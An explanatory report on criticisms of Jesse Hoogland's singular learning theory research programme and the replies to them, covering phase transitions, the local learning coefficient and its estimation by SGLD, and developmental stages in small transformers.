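# Criticisms of Jesse Hoogland's singular learning theory programme, and the replies

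## What Hoogland's programme claims and where he said it could fail

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. It covers models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Jesse Hoogland, a theoretical physicist by training, wants to use the theory to understand and align AI systems. In October 2023 he and several collaborators launched Timaeus, a nonprofit research organisation, for that purpose, and he became its executive director. His critics doubt that the theory describes networks as people train them in practice, and that anyone can reliably measure its central quantity in a large model. Some also don't see how his programme would make AI safer.

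Much of the programme's intellectual direction comes from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who worked at the University of Melbourne when it began. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Hoogland credited Murfet with proposing the agenda of applying SLT to alignment. At the time, Murfet and his students did most of the theory, while Timaeus ran experiments and tried to scale up the tools. Murfet later gave up tenure and became head of research at Timaeus. In 2026 he and Hoogland founded a larger nonprofit with alignment researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported its launch under the name Sequent, and it is now called Resolution.

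The programme starts from the concern that two networks can score equally well on the same data but compute their answers differently, so they may behave differently on untested inputs. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trace this difference to the training data. The data shape the loss landscape, which is the network's error (its loss) as a function of all its weights. The landscape affects how training proceeds, training produces internal structure, and that structure governs behaviour on new inputs. SLT is supposed to explain how the landscape affects training and how training produces that structure.

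In a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland called the programme's central hypothesis "structural Bayesianism", the idea that the geometry of the loss landscape reflects the algorithms a model has learned. His simplest illustration is a dead neuron. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its input falls below a threshold. If this always happens, the weights that carry its output onward can take any value without changing what the network computes. The loss therefore stays flat as those weights vary, which SLT researchers call degeneracy. This example infers geometry from structure, but the programme needs to infer structure from geometry, which is harder.

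### Simplicity as a rate of shrinking

Engineers usually train a network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They start from one setting of the weights and adjust it in small steps, each meant to lower the loss on a small batch of data. This produces a single trained network.

SLT instead describes a Bayesian learner, which holds a probability distribution over all settings of the weights. The learner begins with a prior distribution, and after n data samples it multiplies the density at each setting w by exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on those samples. Strictly, this loss has to be a negative log-likelihood, as most standard training losses are. The learner then rescales the result so that the total probability is one, which gives the posterior. The posterior density at settings with high loss shrinks exponentially as data accumulate.

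How much of the posterior a region of weights collects depends on how low the loss goes there, and also on how much room there is near the bottom. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures the room. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by taking a solution, permitting a small extra loss ε, and asking for the volume V(ε) of nearby settings that stay within the allowance. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows the rule

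V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

with an additional logarithmic factor at some solutions.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w², with its minimum at zero. The settings with w² ≤ ε run from −√ε to √ε, a length of 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. When ε = 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2. The second is ten times as wide, and this ratio grows as ε shrinks. In SLT, a solution with lower λ is simpler because it has more room around it and so takes less precision to specify.

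In a classical statistical model with d parameters and a bowl-shaped minimum, λ is always d/2, so counting parameters is enough to find it. This fails in singular models. Lau and colleagues give the example of the two-parameter loss w₁²w₂⁴, whose λ at the origin is 1/4, a quarter of the value for the ordinary bowl w₁² + w₂². In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) also argue against the common shortcut of measuring complexity by curvature. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature at the minimum, yet their λ values are 1/4 and 1/6.

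Hoogland and van Wingerden also acknowledge that the coefficient, λ, gives limited information about a model. Two models with different coefficients differ in some real way, but models with the same coefficient may also differ. For a large network, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling weights at random around the trained ones.

### A phase transition, worked through

The step from volume to the posterior is short if one is content with a rough argument (Watanabe's proof takes some serious algebraic geometry). After n samples, a setting whose loss exceeds the region's minimum L by ε has lost a factor of exp(−nε) relative to the best setting. Only settings with ε below about 1/n still count for much. By the volume rule, they fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ. The region's total weight in the posterior is therefore about exp(−nL) × n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that weight is its free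 energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lower free energy holds more of the posterior probability. The free energy formula multiplies loss by n, the number of data points, but complexity only by log n, so complexity matters most when data are scarce.

Take two regions. Region A has loss 0.10 and λ = 5, which makes it crude but simple. Region B has loss 0.05 and λ = 20. Ignoring constant terms and using natural logarithms:

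| Samples n | F for region A | F for region B | Region with more of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 188.2 | A |
| 2,325 | 271.3 | 271.3 | about equal |
| 5,000 | 542.6 | 420.3 | B |

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues show that the free energies cross where n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. In this example the ratio is 15/0.05 = 300, which gives n ≈ 2,325. The changeover is abrupt because the posterior odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. The odds are about 230 to 1 for A at 2,200 samples and about 230 to 1 for B at 2,450. A sudden shift of the posterior from one region to another as data grow is called a Bayesian phase transition.

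The neglected constants can shift the crossing. If region B's constant exceeded region A's by 10, the crossing would come roughly 230 samples later. The formula is also asymptotic. Watanabe proved it for n growing without limit, but any actual transition happens at a finite n. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call this a fundamental tension and doubt that theory alone can settle whether the formula holds at a given n.

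They tested the formula on a tiny network that has to compress six features into two dimensions, and whose solutions look like regular polygons. The pentagon has λ = 7 and loss 0.06874, and the hexagon has λ = 8.5 and loss 0.04819. The formula predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon near n = 600. When they drew samples from the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. Below about 400 samples they could no longer sort the solutions cleanly, and they told readers not to make much of any agreement there. This is good evidence that the formula can work at realistic values of n, but it comes from a network small enough for them to derive the coefficients by hand.

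### The bet on phase transitions

None of this yet concerns SGD. The link to it came in July 2023, three months before Timaeus launched, when *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), which Murfet co-wrote, set out a research plan. Developmental interpretability would follow a network through training and understand its structure as it forms, one phase transition at a time, whereas interpretability researchers usually take apart a finished network. Embryologists similarly learn about an animal from the key steps of its growth.

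People who train networks had long used "phase transition" loosely, for any plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop. A favourite example is the appearance of induction heads, components of a language model that detect a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that most of these events are phase transitions in SLT's sense. They admitted that the scientific status of the idea was unclear. In physics, a phase transition belongs to a large population of particles, but a single training run resembles one particle. They still expected a link because the same loss landscape determines where the posterior concentrates and where SGD goes.

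The plan also depended on a second claim, the working hypothesis that enough of what a network knows, though not necessarily all of it, arrives in phase transitions to make them "a valid organizing principle for interpretability". Either claim could be false while the other was true. Training might proceed by sharp jumps that have nothing to do with the posterior, or the jumps might be exactly what SLT describes but account for very little of what the network learns.

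Chen and colleagues later stated the conjecture more carefully. They call a jump during training a dynamical transition, and their "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis" holds that the dynamical transitions in neural network training have underlying Bayesian transitions. But a Bayesian transition need not appear in training, perhaps because a high barrier separates the two regions. They had not observed SGD making the pentagon-to-hexagon switch, for example. Training jumps lower the loss, and a Bayesian transition to lower loss should come with a rise in λ, so the hypothesis could fail mainly if a jump occurs without that rise.

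The posterior changes as the number of samples n grows, whereas SGD changes with the number of training steps. Applying the worked example to a training run therefore also requires assuming that SGD at a given step behaves like the posterior at some n, with n rising as training goes on. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues label this a hypothesis and note that SGD does not necessarily find the parameters that the posterior makes most probable. Hoogland said much the same in his 2025 talk. He treats Bayesian learning as an idealised model of SGD, takes predictions from it and tests them on real networks, and he accepts that this leaves "some kind of gap".

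### Four axes of failure

Hoogland and colleagues gave one section of the July 2023 plan to the reasons it might not work. They listed four "Axes of Failure".

- **Too infrequent.** Only a small fraction of the important structure forms in transitions. Induction heads might, while almost everything else accumulates gradually with no marker to look for.
- **Too frequent.** Transitions go on almost constantly in some part of the weights, and nobody can tell which ones matter. Watching them then saves no work.
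- **Too large.** Many transitions involve most of the network and do not break down further, so the researcher has to reinterpret the whole model each time.
- **Too isolated.** Important structures do form in transitions, but no one can fit the separate pieces together into an account of the final model.

The authors had different degrees of confidence about the four possible problems and offered evidence only against "too large". They cited findings that networks still learn well when training can move the weights only within a very low-dimensional subspace, and that engineers can prune many weights without much harm. The first finding is weaker evidence than it looks, since moving along a single direction can still change every weight in the network. The pruning finding is more relevant. They gave themselves six months to collect and analyse examples of transitions, after which they expected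 to know whether the approach "has legs".

All four axes concern the working hypothesis, specifically how many transitions there are, how big they are, and how well they fit together. The list omits the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning, which the plan describes earlier as an open question. It also omits the difficulty of measurement. Timaeus raised that concern in its first progress report, in February 2024, writing that it had not been clear at the outset whether anyone could estimate SLT's central quantities at sufficient scale.

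When Timaeus introduced itself in October 2023, it stated the strongest critique of developmental interpretability that it knew, which was that phase transitions in training exist, but it was not yet clear how common they are or whether they make a good target for alignment. The doubt about how common they are matches the "too infrequent" axis on the July list. The doubt about alignment goes beyond that list, because transitions could be common, small and easy to piece together and still not help make a model safe.

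The concession that transitions exist needs qualifying, because those researchers had seen in ordinary networks were, in Chen and colleagues' terms, dynamical transitions. Hoogland and van Wingerden wrote in 2023 that transitions of the kind SLT predicts were easiest to confirm in simplified settings, such as the polygon model and networks without nonlinearities. In larger models they expected transitions to be common but "hidden", meaning that the internal structure changes suddenly while the loss, an average over thousands of subtasks, barely moves. This is plausible, but it makes the working hypothesis harder to refute, since a search that finds nothing may have used methods that weren't sensitive enough. Timaeus's answer was to start with small systems in which it could show definitively that transitions exist, and then build better detectors.

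By February 2024 Timaeus had softened the claim. It reported that the changes it found in small transformers were not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps, and it began to call them "developmental stages", a term from biology. It still did not predict that all structure forms in such stages, but it now expected enough of the important structure to do so for developmental interpretability to be "a viable perspective", a more modest claim than that of an organising principle.

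## Mathematical arguments: does a theory of Bayesian learning describe trained networks?

Before Hoogland bet on phase transitions, he presented SLT as the answer to a better-known problem, why neural networks generalise. He introduced the theory in a January 2023 post titled "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick". A network generalises when it does well on data it did not see in training, and large networks do this far better than classical statistics would suggest. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who had worked on the same problem, attended an SLT workshop that June and was not convinced. In November, he argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) that the theory does not explain generalisation at all.

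He starts from the observation that a network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, will classify new digits well. But the same network can often fit random labels too, so it can represent many functions that match its training data and fail on new digits. Training must therefore favour the functions that also work on new digits. This tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well is called inductive bias.

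In a Bayesian learner, the bias comes from the prior over weights and from the parameter-function map, which assigns each setting of the weights the function it computes. If a large share of the settings compute the same function, that function starts with a higher probability. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and a very wide class of maps. Skalse concluded that SLT "abstracts away from both" and so cannot explain why neural networks generalise when other learners with as many parameters do not. On his reading, the theorems only guarantee that a learner does well by the standards of its own implicit prior, which tells us little unless that prior also suits the problems we face.

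Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that the learning coefficient λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map, and that for large n a Bayesian learner's expected generalisation error is about λ/n. He is right, and Skalse's wording was too strong, but a slightly modified version of Skalse's argument still holds. SLT takes the map as an input and calculates how well the learner will do. The general theory does not show that a neural network's map will give a low λ to the functions people care about.

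### The polynomial example

Skalse backed his argument with a learner that has 15 parameters and fits polynomials of up to the fourth degree. As the comments by Murfet and Hoogland imply, its original form was

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The functions f = 1 and f = x⁴ both fit the single data point (1, 1) perfectly. Skalse argued that SLT's learner would favour x⁴, the more complicated function, because it had the lower λ, even though the constant looks like the better guess. When a reader objected that the constant had more freedom, Skalse agreed he had put the parameters "the wrong way around" and corrected the post, presumably by making the constant term the product of five parameters.

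Murfet wrote that he wasn't sure which function had the lower learning coefficient, λ. The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients of the polynomial, and that each function in turn is the true one. The loss then behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five polynomial coefficients. No parameter appears in more than one of these coefficients, so λ is the sum of one contribution from each.

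A coefficient whose true value isn't zero contributes 1/2, as an ordinary bowl does. A coefficient whose true value is zero also contributes 1/2, however many parameters it is a product of. For example, (θ₂θ₃)² stays below ε when |θ₂θ₃| is below √ε, and the area of that region shrinks like √ε times a logarithm. So λ = 5/2 for f = 1, for f = x⁴ and for every other function this learner can represent, in either order of the parameters. (If the only input is ever x = 1, the loss depends on nothing but the sum of the coefficients, and λ is 1/2 at every solution.)

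The volumes near the two functions differ only in their logarithmic factors. The factor is log(1/ε) to the tenth power near the function whose nonzero coefficient is a single parameter, presumably x⁴ in the corrected version, and to the sixth power near the other. Skalse may therefore have ranked the functions correctly, but not for the reason he gave, since their learning coefficients are equal.

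His general point is still correct, and a smaller example shows it. Let

f(x) = a³ + bx⁴

- **If the truth is f = 1**, then a = 1 and b = 0. Near a = 1 the error in a³ is proportional to the error in a, so both parameters behave ordinarily and λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.
- **If the truth is f = x⁴**, then a = 0 and b = 1. The loss now grows like a⁶ in one direction, which contributes only 1/6, so λ = 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3.

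Here x⁴ is the simpler function in SLT's sense. At a tolerance of one millionth, the volume of parameters around x⁴ is about a hundred times the volume around the constant, ignoring constant factors. By Foré's formula, the learner's error would be about 1/n if the truth were constant and 2/(3n) if it were x⁴. Replacing a with a sum of two parameters would make the model overparameterised, with more parameters than it needs, but wouldn't change either value. SLT describes this learner correctly, but the learner favours x⁴ when we would want it to favour the constant.

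### What the replies defend

Hoogland replied in the comments on Skalse's post that the polynomial was probably "pathological", because its symmetries are the same at every point in the parameter space. He thought the interesting symmetries in neural networks were local ones. For example, the output of a ReLU network with one input is a line made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the join between them is invisible and can move as far as the next join without changing the function. A function with fewer visible bends leaves more joins free to move, so simpler functions should have more of this kind of degeneracy.

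Hoogland therefore wanted to compare coefficients within a class of models and ignore their absolute values. He likened this to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. That length also depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant.

His diagnosis fits the 15-parameter polynomial, where λ is the same for every function. It doesn't fit a³ + bx⁴, because the degeneracy there is local, existing only at a = 0, and the two coefficients already belong to the same model. Skalse made the point more generally, replying that Hoogland's pattern probably holds for neural networks but "completely depends on how you parameterise the functions".

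Hoogland agreed, but fell back on the hope that neural networks show something like universality in physics, where very different materials behave alike near a critical point because only their symmetries matter. Most details of the parameter-function map would then be irrelevant, and the loss landscape might contain everything one needs to know about generalisation. Skalse doubted this because fully connected and convolutional networks generalise noticeably differently, which he attributed to their parameter-function maps. Hoogland called his own version of the idea "ambitious", and neither had a theorem to settle the matter.

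The two sides disagreed less than the post's title suggests. Skalse agreed that his example was artificial and thought that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real networks, but he objected that nobody had proved it. One commenter sketched how a proof might begin. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generates the data and a network with four learns them. The spare neuron can duplicate another, and the contributions of the two can then vary continuously without changing the network's output. This freedom lowers λ, and it disappears when the data need all four neurons. The sketch is promising, but it relies on a fact about neural networks, as Skalse said any explanation would have to.

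Murfet clarified what remained in dispute by separating the question of how overparameterised models can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks, among all such models, actually do. He thought SLT came close to answering the first question, subject to doubts about the infinite-data limit and about SGD. He wrote that the existing results were far from answering the second, because nobody knew what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models or what makes a dataset "natural". Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better.

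Murfet did claim one advance on the "why". Watanabe's theory gives a formula for a closely related generalisation error:

G ≈ L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

Here L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution, and ν is a second geometric quantity, the singular fluctuation. The question then becomes why neural networks have low values of all three on natural data. Skalse accepted that this reduction was not trivial, but preferred to study the parameter-function map directly.

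Skalse's preferred explanation is that the map from weights to functions is exponentially biased. With random weights, the probability of getting a particular function falls by about half for every extra bit in its shortest description. A commenter pointed out a gap in this explanation too. Any simple map must give low probability to very complex functions, and this includes the maps of polynomial learners that generalise badly. Skalse's account does not explain why neural networks give low probability to fewer of the useful simple functions than those learners do.

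Murfet accepted that Skalse's criticism of the messaging around SLT was fair. He called the title of Hoogland's January post "clickbaity", since SLT did not yet explain why networks generalise on natural datasets. He defended the text, which described SLT as "a promising route" to understanding generalisation and listed many obstacles. Skalse pointed to a chain of equivalences in the same post, which linked complex singularities to fewer parameters, then to simpler functions, then to better generalisation. Murfet thought the chain was correct in context, but he had met people who believed that SLT had solved the "why" question. He saw the theory's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure.

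Hoogland has also been more careful in discussion than in that title. In a later comment, he wrote that he expects future SLT to make meaningful predictions about inductive biases in deep learning, which implies that it had not yet done so in general. But the confusion continued after the exchange. The host's summary of his 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, still opens with the claim that SLT "explains why neural networks generalize".

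### From the posterior to SGD

Many people's first objection to SLT is that nobody trains networks by Bayesian updating. Skalse explicitly rejected this objection because, in his view, SGD is empirically close to sampling at random from the weights that fit the training data, so a Bayesian model is good enough. Murfet replied that he probably thought the gap between SGD and Bayesian sampling was bigger than Skalse did.

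Another commenter pointed out that networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) sometimes memorise their examples even though a general solution exists. The commenter thought this impossible to explain without separating SGD from Bayesian sampling. Skalse answered that the memorising solution also has some posterior probability, so a Bayesian learner would sometimes find it too. The objection therefore depends on whether SGD finds it much more often than the posterior predicts, and neither gave figures for this.

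Hoogland gave an empirical answer, reporting that under SGD the LLC climbs from about zero during training across a wide range of models. This matches the posterior's shift from simple to complex solutions under the free energy formula. But it is weak evidence for singular learning theory in particular, because almost any account in which networks learn simple things first would predict that some measure of complexity rises.

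In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) modelled the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which degeneracies of the loss surface strongly affect the movement. They showed that, under reasonable settings, the distribution SGD settles into locally is effectively a tempered posterior, where the data count for more or less than in ordinary Bayesian updating, adjusted for which nearby weights SGD can easily reach.

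This result narrows the gap between Bayesian learning and trained networks, but mostly where it matters less for developmental interpretability. It applies to plain SGD late in training, and only if a local steady state exists. It doesn't settle whether the posterior predicts moves between regions, which often happen early in training. The toy-model experiments address that question more directly.

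### Whether the limit is ever reached

Even a perfectly Bayesian learner might not behave as SLT predicts, because the theorems are asymptotic. Skalse considered the infinite-data limit uninteresting because classical learning theory already shows that any sufficiently well-behaved learner generalises given unlimited data, whereas the puzzle is how networks generalise from so little data.

Hoogland usually replies that classical theory's bounds cover the worst case over a whole class of models, which is always very bad for a flexible network. SLT's λ/n is an average rate that depends on the particular true distribution, so it does add something to those bounds. But it is useful only if it holds at realistic n. Murfet told Skalse that this "is an empirical question, not something that is settled at the blackboard". He was pleasantly surprised by how well the free energy formula had worked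 in the small polygon model, and said it remained open whether it would give insight into large language models.

Dmitry Vaintrob, who has published on measuring the learning coefficient, has since made the objection much sharper. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025), he accepts the Bayesian model and the existence of Watanabe's limit, but argues that realistic networks never get near that limit. The theorems hold the number of parameters fixed while n grows, but networks have enormous numbers of parameters, and in the worst case the amount of data needed to guarantee the prediction grows exponentially with some power of that number.

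He also argues that singularities are fragile. The loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4, but adding a tiny term to get w⁴ + 0.0001w² changes λ to 1/2, the ordinary value, in the limit of infinite data. The added term only matters once the loss falls to around 10⁻⁸, so until the number of data points n reaches about 100 million, the limiting value is wrong and the learner behaves as if λ were still 1/4.

In this one-parameter case, the problem is easy to fix by using the approximate singularity over the range where it holds. Vaintrob concedes that his general arguments are not strong by themselves, because worst cases often don't arise in practice. His argument depends on two examples in which he thinks no such approximation works.

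Mean-field theory, a technique from physics, replaces the interactions among many parts with their average effect. Applied to a Bayesian network learning modular addition, it predicts that each neuron's input weights are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The network gets roughly the right answer because the errors of many neurons average out. To first order, the free energy is then a fixed amount per neuron, given by an integral over the whole distribution. In SLT, by contrast, the learning coefficient is always a rational number and depends on the region around a singularity. Vaintrob reports that experiments confirm the mean-field prediction.

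The other is a linear network that has to reproduce a target matrix as the product of two smaller ones. Its Bayesian behaviour depends only on the target's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in different directions. SLT makes a useful prediction if some singular values are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In the weight matrices of real networks, most singular values fall off gradually, roughly as i^(−α) with α between 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the 500th is about 8% of the largest and the 1,000th about 6%, so none is zero and there is no gap at which to place a cutoff. Vaintrob tried treating everything below a cutoff as zero, and found that SLT's prediction got even the scaling of the free energy with n wrong.

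He favours the matrix example, which he called "particularly damning", but it is the less well supported of the two. He left out most of the mathematics and called the step from real training to this linear problem "sketchy". Experiments support the modular-addition example, though it concerns a single artificial task. Together, the examples give good reason not to assume that SLT's limit applies to a large network, but they don't show that it never does.

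Neither Hoogland nor Timaeus appears to have published a direct reply. The nearest thing is an exchange in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 blog post. An SLT researcher objected to describing SLT as a theory of the infinite limit, arguing that scientists routinely use expansions that become exact only in a limit, and that only experiments can show where they work. A critic who collaborates with Vaintrob replied with a guess that could be informative even if wrong. The critic suspected that networks usually start to generalise before n is large enough for SLT's leading terms to outweigh the terms it neglects. If so, the leading terms can't explain generalisation, even for a Bayesian learner.

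Vaintrob admires many of Timaeus's experiments but disputes their interpretation. He praises its work on attention heads and on how a model responds to changes in its training data, but calls these results thermodynamics, because they measure how a system with many parts responds to small disturbances. Such measurements make sense whether or not a singularity governs the network. He would describe them in physicists' terms such as free energy and heat capacity, and would not count them as confirmations of SLT. On this view, an estimated LLC can be informative about a network even when it is far from Watanabe's λ, but experiments then have to show that it is useful, because the theorems no longer guarantee it.

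## Measurements on trained networks: the learning coefficient and phase transitions

If the theorems can't guarantee that an estimated LLC is useful, its usefulness depends heavily on the estimator. Lau and colleagues designed the standard one for networks too large for exact calculation. It works on a checkpoint, which is a copy w* of the weights saved during training.

1. Record the network's loss at w*.
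2. Move the weights a small step. The step combines a push towards lower loss on a small batch of data, a pull back towards w* and some random noise.
3. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, recording the loss as the weights wander around w*.
4. Average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

As a formula,

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of data samples. The inverse temperature, β, controls how strongly the data keep the wandering weights near the bottom of the loss, and Lau and colleagues set it to 1/log n. The wandering procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).

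The one-parameter losses w² and w⁴, whose λ values are 1/2 and 1/4, show why this works. If we ignore the pull towards w*, then with the loss w², w is sampled with density proportional to exp(−nβw²). The average loss is therefore 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. With w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

### How the estimate can mislead

The theory defines λ only at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints aren't minima. From such a point the sampled weights can move to lower loss, which may make the estimate negative, though a true λ never is. Chen and colleagues got negative values at the most degenerate solutions of their polygon model, although the estimates still put the solutions in the right order. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained stable estimates throughout training by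 pulling the weights back towards w* strongly enough. They found it surprising that the method works at all far from a minimum, and left the explanation open.

A strong pull towards the trained weights also distorts the estimate of λ. For their language model, Hoogland and Wang's team replaced n in the formula with the batch size of 100, which makes nβ about 22. They had a practical reason, because the standard setting, which would make nβ about 72,000 with a million samples, requires tiny steps and very long runs. They also set the strength of the pull to at least 100. In a direction where the loss is quadratic with curvature 1, these settings give a contribution to λ of about 0.09, while the true contribution is 1/2. The estimate gets closer to 1/2 in steeper directions, so it depends partly on curvature, which does not affect the true λ.

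In Lau and colleagues' experience, step size matters most. If the steps are too small, the weights don't get far enough from w* before the run ends, and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors raise the estimate and sometimes make the calculation break down. SGLD also needed tuning to stay numerically stable in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), which applied the LLC to networks that generalise long after memorising their data.

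### Checks against known values

Exact values of λ would show how serious these problems are, but few are known for networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds the exact coefficient when the loss is a polynomial in two variables, but even a small network has thousands of parameters.

The main exception is the deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by a series of matrices. It can only compute what a single matrix could, but its loss landscape is highly degenerate. Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for its learning coefficient in 2024. Lau and colleagues generated random networks of this kind with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely followed the formula, even when they started from a minimum that SGD had found.

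Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, also used a small ReLU network to compare SGLD with an older, slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. The two agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples. This is some evidence that small batches don't distort the estimates, but it doesn't show that either estimate was right, because both were calculated with the same formula and the true value was unknown.

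The linear tests also had a gap, because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among all the best solutions, whereas the estimator measures λ at one of them. Hitchcock and Hoogland closed this gap in *From Global to Local* (2025) by constructing solutions whose individual λ they could calculate, and then tested five samplers. Each sampler was right on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Two samplers that adapt the step for each weight, as popular training methods do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

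They also tested individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, in a four-layer language model. They had no true values to compare against, so they checked whether the estimates were stable. An adaptive sampler called RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD didn't. When the steps were too large, the adaptive sampler failed visibly, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number without warning. Earlier work, including the 2024 transformer study, used plain SGLD, so it may have undetected errors of this kind.

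Researchers often reply that they need only relative changes in the LLC. Lau and colleagues, for example, could not calibrate their estimates for an image classifier, but found that training choices that lowered the LLC also raised test accuracy. A constant bias would not affect such comparisons. But Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the bias varied with the kind of solution. SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical solutions and too low at the most degenerate ones, while the adaptive samplers' estimates were too high at typical solutions. If training moves a network from one kind of solution to the other, the sampler could cause part of the measured change.

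They also acknowledge theoretical limitations. The usual proofs that SGLD converges rely on assumptions that fail for deep linear networks, and their own successful experiments fall outside the conditions of Watanabe's theorem. Linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy that other models can have.

### The reply on cost

Measuring the 3-million-parameter language model at all its checkpoints took Hoogland and Wang's team about 200 hours on one high-end graphics processor. That figure is discouraging if naively extrapolated to models a thousand times larger. In February 2025, Timaeus answered that it had scaled the techniques to models with billions of parameters, and that this had removed its main worries about tractability. It said that a few hundred samples, spread over a handful of independent runs, often gave "consistent measurements" even in large models, and that adaptive step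 sizes had made the settings easier to choose. Sampling needs more memory than training, but Timaeus's rule of thumb was that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it.

This is a good answer on the computation required but a much weaker one on accuracy, because consistent measurements can still be wrong. Repeated runs with the same strong pull towards w* would agree with each other and share the same bias. Exact values are available only for linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, so there is nothing to check the estimate against for a language model with billions. Timaeus has shown that it can get a repeatable number from a large model, but evidence that the number is meaningful has to come from its tracking something else.

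### What counts as a phase transition

The programme hoped the learning coefficient would track phase transitions. When Timaeus launched, a commenter on the announcement asked whether anyone had established that these occur outside toy models. The loss curves of larger networks are often S-shaped, with a plateau, a steep drop and another plateau, but the commenter knew of none that was clearly a phase transition in the physicist's sense. The commenter thought the curve for induction heads probably had a more mundane explanation, that the network was learning several components that are useful only together.

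For example, take two weights, a and b, with loss (1 − ab)², and start both at 0.01. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both learn slowly while they are small. If the weights follow the gradient smoothly, the product ab stays below 0.1 for about 60% of the time it takes to reach 0.9. The loss falls only from 1 to 0.81 in that time, then drops to 0.01 in the remaining 40%.

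Murfet replied by distinguishing dynamical transitions from Bayesian ones. In a dynamical transition, SGD is influenced for a while by one critical point (where the gradient of the loss is zero) and then by another. The commenter agreed that the multi-component examples were dynamical transitions, and guessed that it would be easy to prove they had Bayesian counterparts. So the duller explanation doesn't rule out a phase transition, but it does mean that an S-shaped curve isn't evidence of a Bayesian one.

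Murfet proposed estimating the local learning coefficient on both sides of the drop to check that it rises. He conceded that Bayesian transitions in non-toy networks were "not established yet", though he was reasonably confident they exist.

Chen and colleagues had already run this test on their polygon model. They started some SGD runs near a high-loss, four-sided solution so that training would pass through several plateaus, and started 400 others from posterior samples. The losses at the plateaus matched those of solutions they had already classified, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. Their analysis suggested that all the observed transitions had Bayesian counterparts except two, for which it was inconclusive.

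That evidence is encouraging but indirect. They had clearly confirmed only one switch in the posterior, from pentagon to hexagon, and SGD never made that switch. For the switches SGD did make, they argued from the free energy formula, in a range where the constants it leaves out can matter.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues took the method to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their language model had two layers and about 3 million parameters, and learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. A second model, with about 50,000 parameters, had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. The researchers estimated the LLC throughout training and drew a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. They then looked for changes inside each period. In the language model they found these:

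| Stage | Training steps | Change in the language model |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and starts using position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads start attending to the previous token; the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model makes better use of earlier text |
| LM5 | after 17,000 | No significant change found |

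The boundaries depend on how much the researchers smooth the curve, how often they save checkpoints and what they count as flat. But the first four stages appeared in all five training runs compared, so noise is an unlikely explanation. In the regression model, measures of curvature detected only one of the four boundaries that the LLC showed, so the estimate doesn't just measure curvature, despite the bias described earlier. The match with internal changes is harder to judge, because the team searched for changes after drawing the boundaries, and a search over many measures might find matches for arbitrary boundaries too.

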